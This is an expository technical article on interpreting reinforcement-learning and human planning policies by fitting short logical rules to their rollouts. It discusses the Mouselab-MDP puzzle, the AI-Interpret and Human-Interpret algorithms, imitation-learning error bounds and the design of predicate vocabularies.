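# Extracting Readable Logical Rules from Learned Policies by Imitating Their Rollouts

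## What it means to describe a policy by rules

A policy maps each state an agent can be in to an action or to a probability for each action. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, using rewards. The policy is usually stored as the weights of a neural network or as a very large table of numbers, and a person cannot read either as a set of instructions. One remedy is rule extraction, in which a researcher runs the policy many times, records what it does, and fits a short logical rule to the record.

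In *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) used an algorithm called Human-Interpret to obtain a rule from records of people working on a planning puzzle. Slightly shortened, the rule is "Open unobserved end nodes until one shows 48." It describes a policy because it gives a next step for every situation that can come up: if a 48 is showing, stop looking; if not, open another end node, as long as there is one left. It does not name a route through the puzzle or specify where the rewards are. The description is loose, since any end node may come first.

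Human-Interpret fits probabilistic policies to the participants' clicks, samples new clicks from each policy, and then fits a rule to the samples. A probabilistic policy fitted to data that can produce new behaviour is a *generative policy*. The policy that the rule describes is the *interpreted policy*. In Human-Interpret, the same policy fills both roles, so the rule holds for people only as far as the fitted policy resembles them.

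### The planning puzzle

Psychologists call the puzzle Mouselab-MDP and use it to make planning visible. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) explain it in most detail in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*. A player steers a spider across a web (in other experiments, a monkey up a tree) and collects the rewards at the nodes along the way. Three branches leave the start. Each leads to one node, then to a second, and then forks into two end nodes, so the layout is called "3-1-2". That makes twelve nodes, six of them end nodes, and six possible three-step paths.

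All twelve rewards start out hidden. Before moving, the player may click on any node to see its reward, for a fee of 1 per click. The click only reveals the reward; the spider still has to go there to collect it. When the player has seen enough, the arrow keys move the spider along one path, and the score is the sum of the three rewards on that path minus the fees. In the version behind the opening rule, the computer draws each reward with equal probability from four values:

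| Level | Number of nodes | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next to the start) | 3 | −4, −2, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 3 | −8, −4, 4, 8 |
| 3 (end nodes) | 6 | −48, −24, 24, 48 |

The spread of values grows with distance from the start, so this is called the "increasing-variance" version. Of the two other versions, one reverses the order of the levels and the other uses −10, −5, 5 and 10 at every level.

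The rule follows from these values. A hidden node is worth zero on average at every level, but the two lower levels together can shift a path by at most 12 points, while an end node can shift it by 48. No node is worth more than 48, so once a 48 is showing, another click can change little. Each end node holds a 48 with probability 1/4. Someone who follows the rule opens about 3.3 nodes per round on average, and in about 18 percent of rounds, or (3/4)⁶, opens all six end nodes without finding a 48.

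### States, actions and clicks

The standard model for a problem like this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the spider example, the states are the nodes, the actions are the directions, and the rewards are the numbers at the nodes.

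The opening rule, however, is about clicking rather than moving the spider. A click gives the player information without changing the web. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) models clicking as a separate decision process, called a *metalevel* MDP. Its states are belief states, which contain everything the player has seen so far. Its actions are the possible clicks, plus one action that ends the search. Each click brings a reward of −1, and ending the search brings the expected value of the best path given what the player has seen. A policy for this process is a planning strategy that determines what to look at next and when to stop looking.

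This second process is much larger than the one underneath it. Skirzyński and colleagues put the number of belief states at 4¹², over 16 million, which assumes that each of twelve nodes takes one of four values. Counting "still hidden" as a fifth possibility gives 5¹², about 244 million. On either count, a one-line rule replaces a table with millions of entries.

A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end. For example, a policy might open three end nodes with values of −24, 24 and 48, and then stop. The *return* of a rollout is its total reward, in general r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The metalevel process has no discounting (γ = 1), so the return here is −1 − 1 − 1 + 48 = 45, with the two unopened nodes on the chosen path counted at their average of zero. Because the return of a single rollout depends heavily on luck, researchers compare policies by their expected return,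 which they estimate by averaging over many rollouts.

A *demonstration* is one state-action pair from a rollout of the interpreted policy, such as opening a third end node when −24 and 24 are showing. *Imitation learning* fits a policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations, for instance by learning which node to open next from recorded clicks, without the scores.

### From tests to a formula

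The rule itself consists of *predicates*. A predicate is a true-or-false test on a state and an action, such as "this node has not been opened". The available predicates, together with the grammar for combining them, make up a *domain-specific language* (DSL) for the environment. In the journal version of the Human-Interpret paper, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2023), *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, the opening rule first appears as a formula:

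`not(is_observed) and is_leaf and not(is_max_observed)`

The formula accepts a click if the node is still hidden, if it is an end node (a "leaf"), and if the highest possible value, 48, has not yet turned up. Formulas of this family are in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF): one or more alternatives joined by OR, each of them a list of predicates, possibly negated, joined by AND. In symbols,

h(s, a) = (f₁₁ ∧ … ∧ f₁ₙ) ∨ … ∨ (fₘ₁ ∧ … ∧ fₘₖ),

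where every f is a predicate on the pair (s, a). The rule about the 48 has a single alternative. The same paper gives an example with two, in which "roots" are the three nodes next to the start. One alternative accepts a click on a hidden root while at least one root remains hidden. The other accepts a click on any hidden node once all three roots are open. Joined by OR, they amount to a simple order of search: the roots first, then anything else.

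A formula only sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so turning it into behaviour also requires a way to choose among the acceptable ones. The usual convention, from *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019), is to choose uniformly at random among the actions that the formula accepts in the current state. The result is called the *rule-induced policy*. At the start of a round, it opens one of the six end nodes, each with probability 1/6. If that click does not reveal a 48, it opens one of the remaining five, each with probability 1/5. Once a 48 is showing, the formula accepts no further clicks and the search ends.

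People tend to think of such a rule as a sequence, so Human-Interpret rewrites the formula as `not(is_observed) and is_leaf UNTIL is_max_observed`. A rule that states steps in order, with conditions such as UNTIL and UNLESS, is a *procedural formula*. The English sentence at the start of this section translates the formula above.

### Predicting, matching, explaining

Someone may want a rule to predict a policy's actions, match its performance, or explain how it works internally. These aims need different evidence, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

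For prediction, the measure is *agreement*, the share of choices on which the rule and the interpreted policy coincide. A researcher measures it by comparing their choices in the states that come up in rollouts. For matching, the measure is return, which the researcher finds by letting the rule act on its own and counting the reward. For the increasing-variance puzzle, Skirzyński and colleagues found that a flowchart much like the opening rule earned 39.17 points per round, 98 percent of the optimal policy's 39.97. That figure alone doesn't show how often the two agree. Suppose a policy opens the end nodes from left to right, a rule opens them from right to left, and both stop at a 48. They have the same expected return but never agree on the first click.

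More seriously, an imitation can also agree closely with the original policy and still earn far less reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs a decision process of T steps in which the original policy earns T, and compares two crude imitations, of which the one that agrees more with the original earns nothing. That imitation always goes left. It differs from the original on a share of steps that shrinks like 1/T, but it makes its mistakes where they are fatal. The other imitation always goes right and earns T − α, with α smaller than 1, even though it differs from the original on a constant share of steps however long the process is.

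Such cases turn up in measurements. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) compares several rule sets for one trained agent. The set that reproduced the agent's actions most accurately, at about 80 percent, had a reward score of 10.10. Another set, with an accuracy of only about 70 percent, scored 10.88, close to the agent's own 11.08. Outside reinforcement learning, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found simple stand-ins for regression networks that tracked the networks closely but predicted the data worse than linear models fitted to the data directly. Careful work now reports both fidelity to the original model and performance on the task, as Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do in *ReShap* for decision trees and regression models that imitate game-playing networks.

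An extraction method can favour earning reward over matching what the agent does, without its users noticing. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that several popular methods lean towards reward because they give most weight to the demonstrations where reward is at stake. By their count, explanations from one such method succeeded only about 40 percent of the time on a combat task in StarCraft II. This bias towards reward may not matter to someone who wants a good controller, but it is a plain failure for someone who wants to know what the agent will do next.

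Explaining a policy's inner workings is the hardest of the three, and rollouts alone cannot establish what they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method: two systems are equivalent only if both process and outcome match, and comparing outputs tests only the outcome. A lookup table, a neural network and a person looking for the big number could all produce the same clicks. Jain and colleagues likewise note that many different cognitive mechanisms could produce any observed human behaviour.

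Mouselab-MDP narrows this gap. In an ordinary choice experiment the researcher sees only the final route, and many planning strategies lead to the same route. Clicks show the order in which the player gathered information, so a rule about clicks partly explains how the player arrived at the route. But the rule still describes only behaviour. It doesn't show whether the player clicked out of habit, by calculation, or because they remembered an instruction from the last round. Having to pay for each look may also change how people plan.

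### From programs to planning strategies

Two papers from 2018 established the approach of imitating a neural policy with something easier to read. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaves like it. Their program for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 available sensors, and it chooses between two target engine speeds based on the car's position relative to the middle of the track. Bastani and colleagues used an algorithm called VIPER to extract decision trees, mainly so that they could prove properties of the policy. Software can verify a tree with several hundred nodes, though a person would struggle to understand it.

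Silver and colleagues developed Logical Program Policies to train agents to play a game from one to five demonstrations. The method learns a DNF formula because short formulas generalise well from little data. It was not designed to explain an existing policy, and it gave the user little control over the formula's length or quality. AI-Interpret, by Skirzyński and colleagues, builds on this method and lets the user cap the formula's size, set a minimum return, and allow demonstrations that no short formula fits to be set aside. The share of demonstrations that remains is the rule's *support*.

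AI-Interpret described optimal strategies so that people could use them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page, *Interpretable Strategy Discovery*, the success of AI-Interpret's flowcharts led the group to work on procedural descriptions and on the planning that people already do. The result was Human-Interpret, which instead gives researchers rules that describe how people plan.

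Researchers still fit readable models to the rollouts of neural policies. Qian and colleagues record 1,000 episodes per environment before fitting anything. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) applies programmatic policies to scheduling and limits their depth to four, noting that large programs are hard for people to understand. The tradeoff between size and performance therefore matters as much as it did in 2018.

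Whatever the form of the rule, the work goes through the same steps:

1. Obtain a policy, by training, by exact calculation, or by fitting one to recorded behaviour.
2. Sample rollouts from it and split them into demonstrations.
3. Write a vocabulary of predicates for the environment.
4. Fit a short formula that accepts the demonstrated actions and rejects worse ones.
5. Run the formula as a policy, and compare its return and its choices with those of the interpreted policy.
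6. Turn the formula into instructions, and find out whether people can follow them.

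## Obtaining a policy and sampling its rollouts

AI-Interpret starts from an existing policy, either trained or computed, while Human-Interpret starts from recorded clicks and has to fit a policy to them before it can sample rollouts.

### Policies computed in advance

For the planning puzzle, Skirzyński and colleagues computed optimal policies by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a problem. A click opens a node for good, so after at most twelve clicks the only action left is to stop. The value of stopping is known in every belief state b, and the value of a click c follows from the values of the belief states b′ that it can lead to:

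Q(b, stop) = expected value of the best path in b

Q(b, c) = −1 + Σ P(b′ | b, c) · V(b′), where V(b′) is the largest Q in b′

Suppose one end node is still hidden. The best path without it is worth 30, and the other two nodes on the hidden node's path add up to zero. Stopping earns 30. Clicking the node costs 1 and reveals a 48 with probability 1/4, in which case the player switches paths. Clicking is worth −1 + (3 × 30 + 48)/4 = 33.5, so the optimal policy clicks. If the best path were already worth 48, clicking would be worth 47, and the policy would stop.

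The calculation gives a value for every action in every state, so it ranks the actions as well as picking one. It also grows quickly. A web of twenty nodes with five possibilities per node has about 95 trillion belief states. For larger problems, researchers instead train a policy, usually a neural network, and rank the actions by its scores. Rule extraction works the same way in both cases, as long as the researcher can run the policy and get its ranking of the available actions.

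### From recorded clicks to a generative policy

The main test of Human-Interpret used recorded behaviour from 180 people, who each played 20 training rounds and 10 test rounds, for a total of 5,400 click sequences. Each sequence contains what the player had seen at every step and what they did next, including the decision to stop. Unlike a policy, these records can't be queried for what a player would have done in some other state. They also mix strategies. One of the three groups of participants received feedback on every click, designed to teach the optimal strategy, while another received none. One short formula for all 5,400 sequences would have to cover people who open the end nodes first, people who begin near the start, and people who never click.

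Skirzyński and colleagues therefore sort the sequences into clusters and fit one policy to each. The policies have *softmax* form, which means that every available action gets a score and the scores are turned into probabilities:

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(wᵢ · f(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(wᵢ · f(s, a′))

Here f(s, a) is a list of 19 numerical features of action a in state s, and wᵢ is the list of 19 weights for cluster i. The sum runs over all actions available in s. If one action scores one point higher than another, it is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

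Some features describe the node, such as its depth, whether it is an end node, and how many of its siblings the player has opened. Others depend on what the player knows, such as whether the node lies on the path that currently looks best. One feature is 0 for stopping and −1 for every click, so its weight represents a general readiness to stop. Skirzyński and colleagues took part of the list from the predicate vocabulary and designed the rest by hand. These features can't represent a strategy that depends on something outside the list, no matter how many clicks are in the data.

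If the researchers knew which sequences belonged together, fitting the weights would be routine. If they knew the weights, they could work out which policy had probably produced each sequence. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) is a general method for such circular problems, and it alternates between the two tasks:

1. Choose starting weights for k policies.
2. Compute the probability of each click sequence under each policy, and divide the sequence among the policies in proportion.
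3. Refit the weights of each policy, counting every sequence according to its share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly changes.

If one policy gives the three actions in a sequence probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the products are 0.15 and 0.01. EM then assigns 94 percent of the sequence to the first policy and 6 percent to the second. Because EM assigns sequences rather than participants, a participant who changes strategy halfway through the experiment can appear in two clusters.

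Step 3 is a well-studied problem. Reverdy and Leonard (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, give conditions under which it is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. EM as a whole has no such guarantee, and different starting weights can lead to different clusters. Human-Interpret runs ten times and keeps a strategy only if at least seven of the runs find it. The clustering takes up to two and a half days of a five-day computation.

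### The printed likelihood

The formula that Skirzyński and colleagues print for the quantity that EM maximises cannot be right as it stands:

M(D | W) = Σᵢ Σ_C Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ πᵢ(a | s, wᵢ)

It sums the probabilities of individual actions across each sequence C, all sequences and all clusters. But the probability of a sequence is the product of its actions' probabilities. The sum gives the same score to a sequence whose two actions have probabilities of 1 and 0 as to one with 0.5 and 0.5, although the policy could never produce the first.

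There is a second fault, and it would defeat the clustering. The weights of each cluster appear in a term of their own, and all of these terms have the same form. Whatever weights are best for one cluster are then best for every cluster, and the maximum consists of k copies of a single policy. A likelihood that separates strategies multiplies within a sequence and adds across clusters. With equal weight on each cluster, it is

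L(W) = Π_C Σᵢ (1/k) Π₍ₛ,ₐ₎ πᵢ(a | s, wᵢ)

The same paper uses this form later, when it compares different numbers of clusters, so the printed sum is probably an error in the text and not in the program. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the product.

Human-Interpret later chooses how many strategies to report by trying every number of clusters from 1 to 20 and deriving a rule for each cluster. It scores each set of rules by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit to people's clicks and penalises extra parameters. To measure fit, it assumes that a person follows the rule with probability 1 − ε at each step and otherwise picks an action that the rule forbids, with a separate ε for each cluster. It excludes any set in which a cluster has no rule. The best-scoring set can still contain a cluster whose rule fits many of its members' clicks badly, such as the "no planning"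 cluster.

Such records can also be used for inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's actions and then derives a policy from it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) contrast this with fitting a policy directly to the actions in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. For a study of how people plan, copying the clicks has the advantage of not assuming that people are maximising anything.

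### What the conversion to a uniform policy discards

Human-Interpret doesn't sample the softmax policies directly. It first replaces each of them by a policy that chooses uniformly among the most probable actions. If B(s) is the set of actions with the highest probability in state s, then

π̄ᵢ(a | s) = 1/|B(s)| if a is in B(s), and 0 otherwise

This converted policy is the interpreted policy. Three possible actions are enough to show what it leaves out:

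| | Open an end node | Stop | Open a node next to the start | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| State B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 |
| State C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | ½, ½, 0 |

The conversion keeps only the most probable action in each state, discarding how much more probable it is than the others and how the others rank. It therefore assigns the same action to states A and B, although the fitted policy almost always chooses that action in A and chooses a different one 60 percent of the time in B. It assigns different actions to B and C, although the fitted policy behaves almost identically in them.

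The conversion is especially likely to distort the decision to stop, because it compares stopping with each click separately rather than with all the clicks together. Suppose that, at the start of a round, the softmax policy gives each of the six end nodes a probability of 0.14, stopping 0.16, and the other nodes almost nothing. It then opens at least one node in about 84 percent of rounds, whereas the converted policy always stops immediately. The conversion can also magnify the effect of small weights. A weight of 0.01 on the number of opened siblings makes the softmax policy only 1 percent more likely to open a node with one opened sibling than an otherwise identical node with none, but the converted policy always chooses the node with the opened sibling over the other.

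Converting the policy is still useful because the rule-induced policy also chooses uniformly within a set of actions. A formula can therefore in principle match the converted policy perfectly, which is impossible for a policy with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The conversion also removes slips that don't belong in a description of a strategy. However, it discards the information needed to tell whether the action with probability 0.35 was a slip or one of two actions the original policy habitually chose between.

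Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make a related distinction between imitation learning, where the learner receives only the action the expert chose, and knowledge distillation, where it receives the expert's whole distribution over actions. The softmax policy provides the full distribution needed for distillation, but Human-Interpret keeps only the chosen actions, which are enough for imitation.

### How many rollouts to sample

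AI-Interpret fits its formulas to 64 rollouts and estimates a policy's return from 100,000. Skirzyński and colleagues also report results for fitting to 8 and 128 rollouts. Human-Interpret fits to 128 rollouts per cluster and estimates return from 10,000. The sample sizes differ so much because fitting and estimating have different sampling requirements.

Every situation that the rule should cover has to appear at least once in the rollouts used for fitting. If a situation occurs in a share p of rollouts, a sample of n rollouts misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, under the opening rule, about 18 percent of rounds include a situation in which all six end nodes are open and none shows a 48. A sample of eight rollouts misses this situation about one time in five, and a sample of 64 almost never does. If a situation occurs in only 1 percent of rounds, 64 rollouts miss it about half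 the time and 128 miss it more than a quarter of the time. Seeing it at least once with 95 percent probability takes 299 rollouts. Larger samples take more computation because the program has to evaluate each of the more than 14,000 predicates in the vocabulary on every demonstration.

Average return is hard to estimate because the return of a single round varies widely by chance. Under the opening rule, its standard deviation is about 13 points, and the standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. With 64 rollouts, the standard error is about 1.7 points, twice the 0.8-point gap between the flowchart and the optimal policy, so a researcher who compared the two policies on the fitting sample alone could easily rank them in the wrong order. The standard error falls to 0.13 points with 10,000 rollouts and 0.04 with 100,000.

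### Which actions count as wrong

Demonstrations contain only the actions the policy took, so a formula that accepts every action would accept every demonstration. The fitting procedure therefore also needs negative examples, which are state-action pairs that the formula should reject.

Logical Program Policies, the method of Silver and colleagues on which AI-Interpret builds, treats every available action that the demonstrator did not take as a negative example. It has only a handful of demonstrations and no policy to consult, so it has little other evidence of which actions are bad. This causes problems when several actions are equally good. At the start of a round in the puzzle, there are thirteen actions, consisting of twelve clicks and stopping. A policy that follows the opening rule picks one of the six end nodes at random. The other five then become negative examples, although the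 policy was equally likely to pick any of them. Over 64 rollouts, each end node is a positive example about 11 times and a negative one about 53 times, all in the same state. No formula can satisfy both sets of labels, and one that rejects all end nodes matches most of them.

AI-Interpret uses as negative examples only actions that the policy ranks lower than the one it took. At the start of the round, these are stopping and the six nodes that are not end nodes. The five unused end nodes get no label, so the contradiction disappears. This is also a practical reason to fit a policy to human clicks before looking for rules, because without a policy there is no ranking.

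The quality of the ranking depends on the policy it comes from. In Human-Interpret, the converted policy ranks every action below the most probable one as equally bad. In state B of the table above, stopping therefore becomes a negative example, even though the fitted policy stops there 35 percent of the time. A researcher could protect such near-ties by requiring a minimum gap in probability before labeling an action wrong, but the resulting rule would be looser.

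### Whose states the sample contains

All of these demonstrations come from states that the interpreted policy reached. When the rule chooses the actions instead, those actions determine which states come next. One wrong action can lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where another wrong action is more likely. This is called *covariate shift*, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list it among the longstanding problems of imitation learning.

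Human-Interpret's vocabulary for the puzzle, for example, has a predicate for "the last node opened showed the highest possible value", while the opening rule in the previous section used one for "the highest possible value is showing somewhere". A policy that stops as soon as it sees a 48 never reaches a state in which the two differ, so its rollouts give no reason to prefer either. Suppose someone following the rule finds a 48, clicks once more by mistake, and reveals a −24. They would stop under the second predicate but continue until they found another 48 under the first.

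How much can drift cost? Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard answer in 2010. Assume that a rollout lasts T steps, that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the policy is deterministic. Let εₜ be the probability that the rule disagrees with the policy at step t, in states from the policy's own rollouts, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all steps. Until its first wrong action, the rule visits the same states as the policy, so the probability that the first error comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case, the rule earns nothing from then on and loses T − t + 1. Adding up over all steps gives

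J(policy) − J(rule) ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T²ε

where J is the expected return. The bound is quadratic in T because longer rollouts bring more chances to make the first error and also more reward to lose after it. It is not just pessimism. The imitation that always goes left, in the example by Bastani and colleagues, disagrees with the original on about 1/T of the steps and loses the entire return of T, which is what T² × 1/T predicts.

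Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to rules, it works as follows:

1. Fit a rule to the policy's rollouts.
2. Run the rule and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the policy what it would do in those states, and add the answers to the demonstrations.
4. Fit a new rule to everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

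The sample now includes the states that the rule itself reaches. Let ε′ be the rate at which the rule disagrees with the policy in those states, and let u be the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the policy takes over immediately afterwards. Each of the T steps then contributes at most u times the probability of an error at that step, so the total loss is at most uTε′. By DAgger's theorem, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the fitted rules has a loss of at most uTε* plus a constant, where ε* is the error of the best available rule on all the collected data.

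For T = 100 and an error rate of 1 percent, the quadratic bound is 100, which is the whole return, so the bound is uninformative. The linear bound is 1 point plus the constant for u = 1, and 5 points plus the constant for u = 5. The improvement shrinks as u grows, and if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the rollout, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again. The two bounds also use different error rates, and a short formula will usually make more errors when it has to cover the states it reaches itself as well as the policy's.

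The theorem also assumes a "no-regret" learner, one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. Many convex problems have such learners, but a heuristic search for short formulas isn't guaranteed to be one. DAgger can still help in practice, and VIPER builds on it by giving more weight to states where a wrong action loses more reward.

AI-Interpret and Human-Interpret fit their formulas only to the interpreted policy's own rollouts. The risk of drift is modest in the puzzle because a round has at most thirteen decisions, and about four under the opening rule. Both algorithms also run each candidate formula and compare its return with a target, which reveals drift that lowers the return but not drift that leaves it unchanged.

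DAgger would also be difficult to use with human data because its third step needs an expert who can respond in any state, and the participants are no longer available. The softmax policy can replace them, since it gives probabilities for every state. But in states that no participant reached, those probabilities are extrapolated from 19 weights. A rule fitted to many of them would describe the softmax model more faithfully without necessarily describing people any better.

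## Writing the logical language

Before a program can fit a rule to the demonstrations, someone has to decide which tests the rule may use. The fitting algorithm does not work on the puzzle itself. It works on a row of zeros and ones for each state-action pair, with one entry for each of the m predicates in the DSL:

v(s, a) = ⟨f₁(s, a), …, fₘ(s, a)⟩

If two clicks have the same row, every formula accepts both or rejects both. In a DSL with only the predicates `is_observed` and `is_leaf`, a click on a hidden end node has the row (0, 1) whether or not a 48 is showing. So no formula in this language can make the player stop at a 48, however many rollouts the researcher collects.

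### Choosing the primitives

In the Human-Interpret paper, Skirzyński and colleagues give a recipe for building a DSL. The researcher starts with the task and the strategies that earlier work attributes to people, breaks those strategies into elementary operations, and writes a predicate for each. The researcher then adds predicates for properties of the environment that none of the known strategies use. The paper's example is a choice between gambles whose payoffs are hidden in a table. Psychologists have already catalogued the strategies for such choices, and the researcher can add predicates for other properties of the environment, such as whether a gamble is the second most promising or the least explored so far. For chess, the paper proposes predicates that test how often a player has considered a move, how many steps ahead the player has looked, and how much the latest look changed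 the player's opinion of the move.

If the vocabulary starts from known strategies, the algorithm will probably rediscover them. It can find an unknown strategy only if the researcher happened to add the extra properties needed to express it. The group reports that analysing the problem and writing the DSL took about two weeks, while the computation took five days.

### The Mouselab vocabulary

For the planning puzzle, Skirzyński and colleagues wrote 41 predicates by hand, in three groups:

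| Group | Number | What the predicates describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 | The node that the player might click | `is_leaf`, `is_observed` |
| General | 15 | The state of the search | `are_roots_observed`, `is_previous_observed_max` |
| Comparative | 12 | How a node ranks within a set of nodes | `has_largest_depth`, `has_best_path` |

A comparative predicate such as "deepest" has no truth value until someone specifies a set of nodes to compare. The DSL therefore has two *second-order* predicates, which take other predicates as arguments.

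`among(A, B)` is true of a node if it satisfies A and also satisfies B within the set of nodes that satisfy A. For example, `among(not(is_observed), has_largest_depth)` accepts a hidden node if no other hidden node is deeper. At the start of a round, it accepts the six end nodes. Once all six are open, it accepts the three nodes on level 2, whereas `not(is_observed) and is_leaf` would accept nothing. This single predicate can therefore describe a search from the ends of the web back towards the start. In the flowcharts for participants, it appears as the question "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?"

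`all(A, B)` is true if every node that satisfies A also satisfies B. For example, `all(not(is_observed), has_largest_depth)` is true when all hidden nodes are on the same level. A player who works outwards from the start reaches such a state after opening the six nodes on levels 1 and 2. The value of `all` is the same for every click in a given state, so it can mark a phase of the search but can't pick out a node. It has been of little use to readers. None of the three flowcharts contains it, and Human-Interpret deletes every `all` predicate from a formula before rewriting the formula as steps.

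A *context-free grammar* generates the combinations. It is a list of replacement rules, and a derivation starts from the symbol START and replaces symbols until only predicates are left. Here is one derivation from the grammar that Skirzyński and colleagues print in an appendix:

```
START
→ among(PREDS_AMONG_PRED_PRED)
→ among(PREDS_PRED, AMONG_PARENT)
→ among(PRED, AMONG_PARENT)
→ among(not(is_observed), AMONG_PARENT)
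→ among(not(is_observed), has_parent_highest_value)
```

The resulting predicate accepts a hidden node if its parent shows a higher value than the parents of the other hidden nodes. If only end nodes are still hidden, and one node on level 2 shows an 8 while the other two show a −4, it accepts the two end nodes behind the 8. Human-Interpret found a strategy that consists only of this predicate, repeated for as long as it applies. The strategy corresponds to best-first search, a standard computer science method that always continues from the most promising point found so far.

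The grammar is also probabilistic. It gives each replacement for a symbol equal probability, so a predicate that takes more choices to build generally starts out less probable.

The grammar expands the 41 predicates into 14,206 predicates. In a rough count, 14 base predicates and their negations give 28 tests, which form 364 pairs once the contradictory ones are left out. Each pair can be combined with any of the 12 comparative predicates, under either `among` or `all`, which gives 364 × 12 × 2 = 8,736 combinations. The actual grammar excludes some of these and adds others, for instance by testing for each level separately.

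### Too few predicates or too many

A larger language can express more rules but takes more time to use. For each cluster of click sequences, Human-Interpret takes up to an hour to evaluate all the predicates and up to another hour to compute formulas. Because it tries every number of clusters from 1 to 20, it has to describe 210 clusters in total.

A larger language also produces more rules that fit by accident. Suppose a behaviour appears only ten times in the demonstrations, and an irrelevant predicate is true half the time. The chance of it being true all ten times is 1 in 1,024. With 14,206 such predicates, about 14 would pass, and any of them could end up in the rule. With twenty cases, almost certainly none would pass. Real predicates overlap, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that accidental fits are mainly a danger for rare behaviour. AI-Interpret guards against them by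 testing each formula on demonstrations it held back.

Logical Program Policies, the method on which AI-Interpret builds, gives a formula zero probability if it rejects even one held-back demonstration. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the search can therefore fail to find any formula if the predicates are too specific or too general. In the constant-variance version of the puzzle, Logical Program Policies found a formula in six of ten runs with 8 rollouts, but in none with 64 or 128. It probably did worse with more rollouts because larger samples contain more unusual situations that short formulas in the language can't cover.

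Even a vocabulary of 14,206 predicates has gaps. One general predicate tests whether stopping now would earn at least a certain amount, and the printed grammar includes nine amounts, from −30 to 30. In the earlier example with one hidden end node, the optimal policy clicks as long as the best path is worth less than 44. No predicate in the list has that threshold, and adding thousands more combinations of the existing predicates would not be a sensible way to get it.

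### A strategy that the language could not express

Human-Interpret missed a common strategy because of one such gap. When Jain and colleagues went through the same experiment by hand, they found that people used a "Consecutive second maximum strategy" in about 6 percent of trials, making it the third most frequent of the important strategies. People opened end nodes in random order and stopped once two in a row showed the second-highest value, which is 24 in this version. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the DSL had no predicate for the second-highest reward.

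That explanation is probably incomplete. The printed grammar includes `is_previous_observed_positive`, and an end node that is positive but not the maximum must show a 24, so a formula could identify a single 24 indirectly. But the strategy depends on the last two clicks, and the predicates about previous clicks cover only the last one. Adding "the last node showed the second-highest value" would therefore not be enough. The language needs a predicate for two in a row, or some way to refer to clicks before the last one.

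The algorithm could instead have found a short, readable rule for a different strategy, in which the player never stops early. Each end node shows a 24 with probability 1/4, so the chance that two consecutive 24s turn up within the first five clicks is about 20 percent. In the other 80 percent of rounds, the player opens all six end nodes. If the algorithm sets aside the rounds it can't describe, the remaining ones fit the rule "open every end node" perfectly.

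### Does the method tolerate an incomplete language?

Skirzyński and colleagues argue that even a "highly incomplete" DSL would probably yield approximate descriptions of some strategies, because AI-Interpret can drop demonstrations that the language cannot describe. Their benchmark partly supports this. In 120 runs on versions of the puzzle, Logical Program Policies found a formula 26 times. AI-Interpret found one every time, and its formulas described about 59 percent of the demonstrations on average.

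However, these runs all used the full vocabulary, which the group had written for this puzzle. Neither paper's main text reports rerunning the algorithm with predicates removed. The benchmark shows that AI-Interpret returns a formula where the older method fails, but not whether that formula is a fair approximation when important predicates are missing.

Suppose the DSL had no predicate that could detect a 48. The natural rule would then be to open all six end nodes and stop. The best of six end nodes is worth 42.97 points on average, and the clicks deduct 6, so this rule earns 36.97 points per round, or 92 percent of the optimal policy's 39.97. AI-Interpret was set to require only 70 percent for this puzzle, so the rule would pass easily even though it omits the condition for stopping early, which is half of the strategy.

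For the human data, one of the five strategies that Human-Interpret produced was to open all the end nodes, sibling by sibling. It closely resembles a strategy that Jain and colleagues found by hand, but lacks the condition for stopping early. Skirzyński and colleagues count it as a false positive. They think the algorithm removed the relevant clicks because the DSL could not describe them.

The method still produces readable rules when the logical language lacks a predicate. This can hide the gap, because a rule with a missing condition looks the same as a complete one. Low support is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which predicate is missing.

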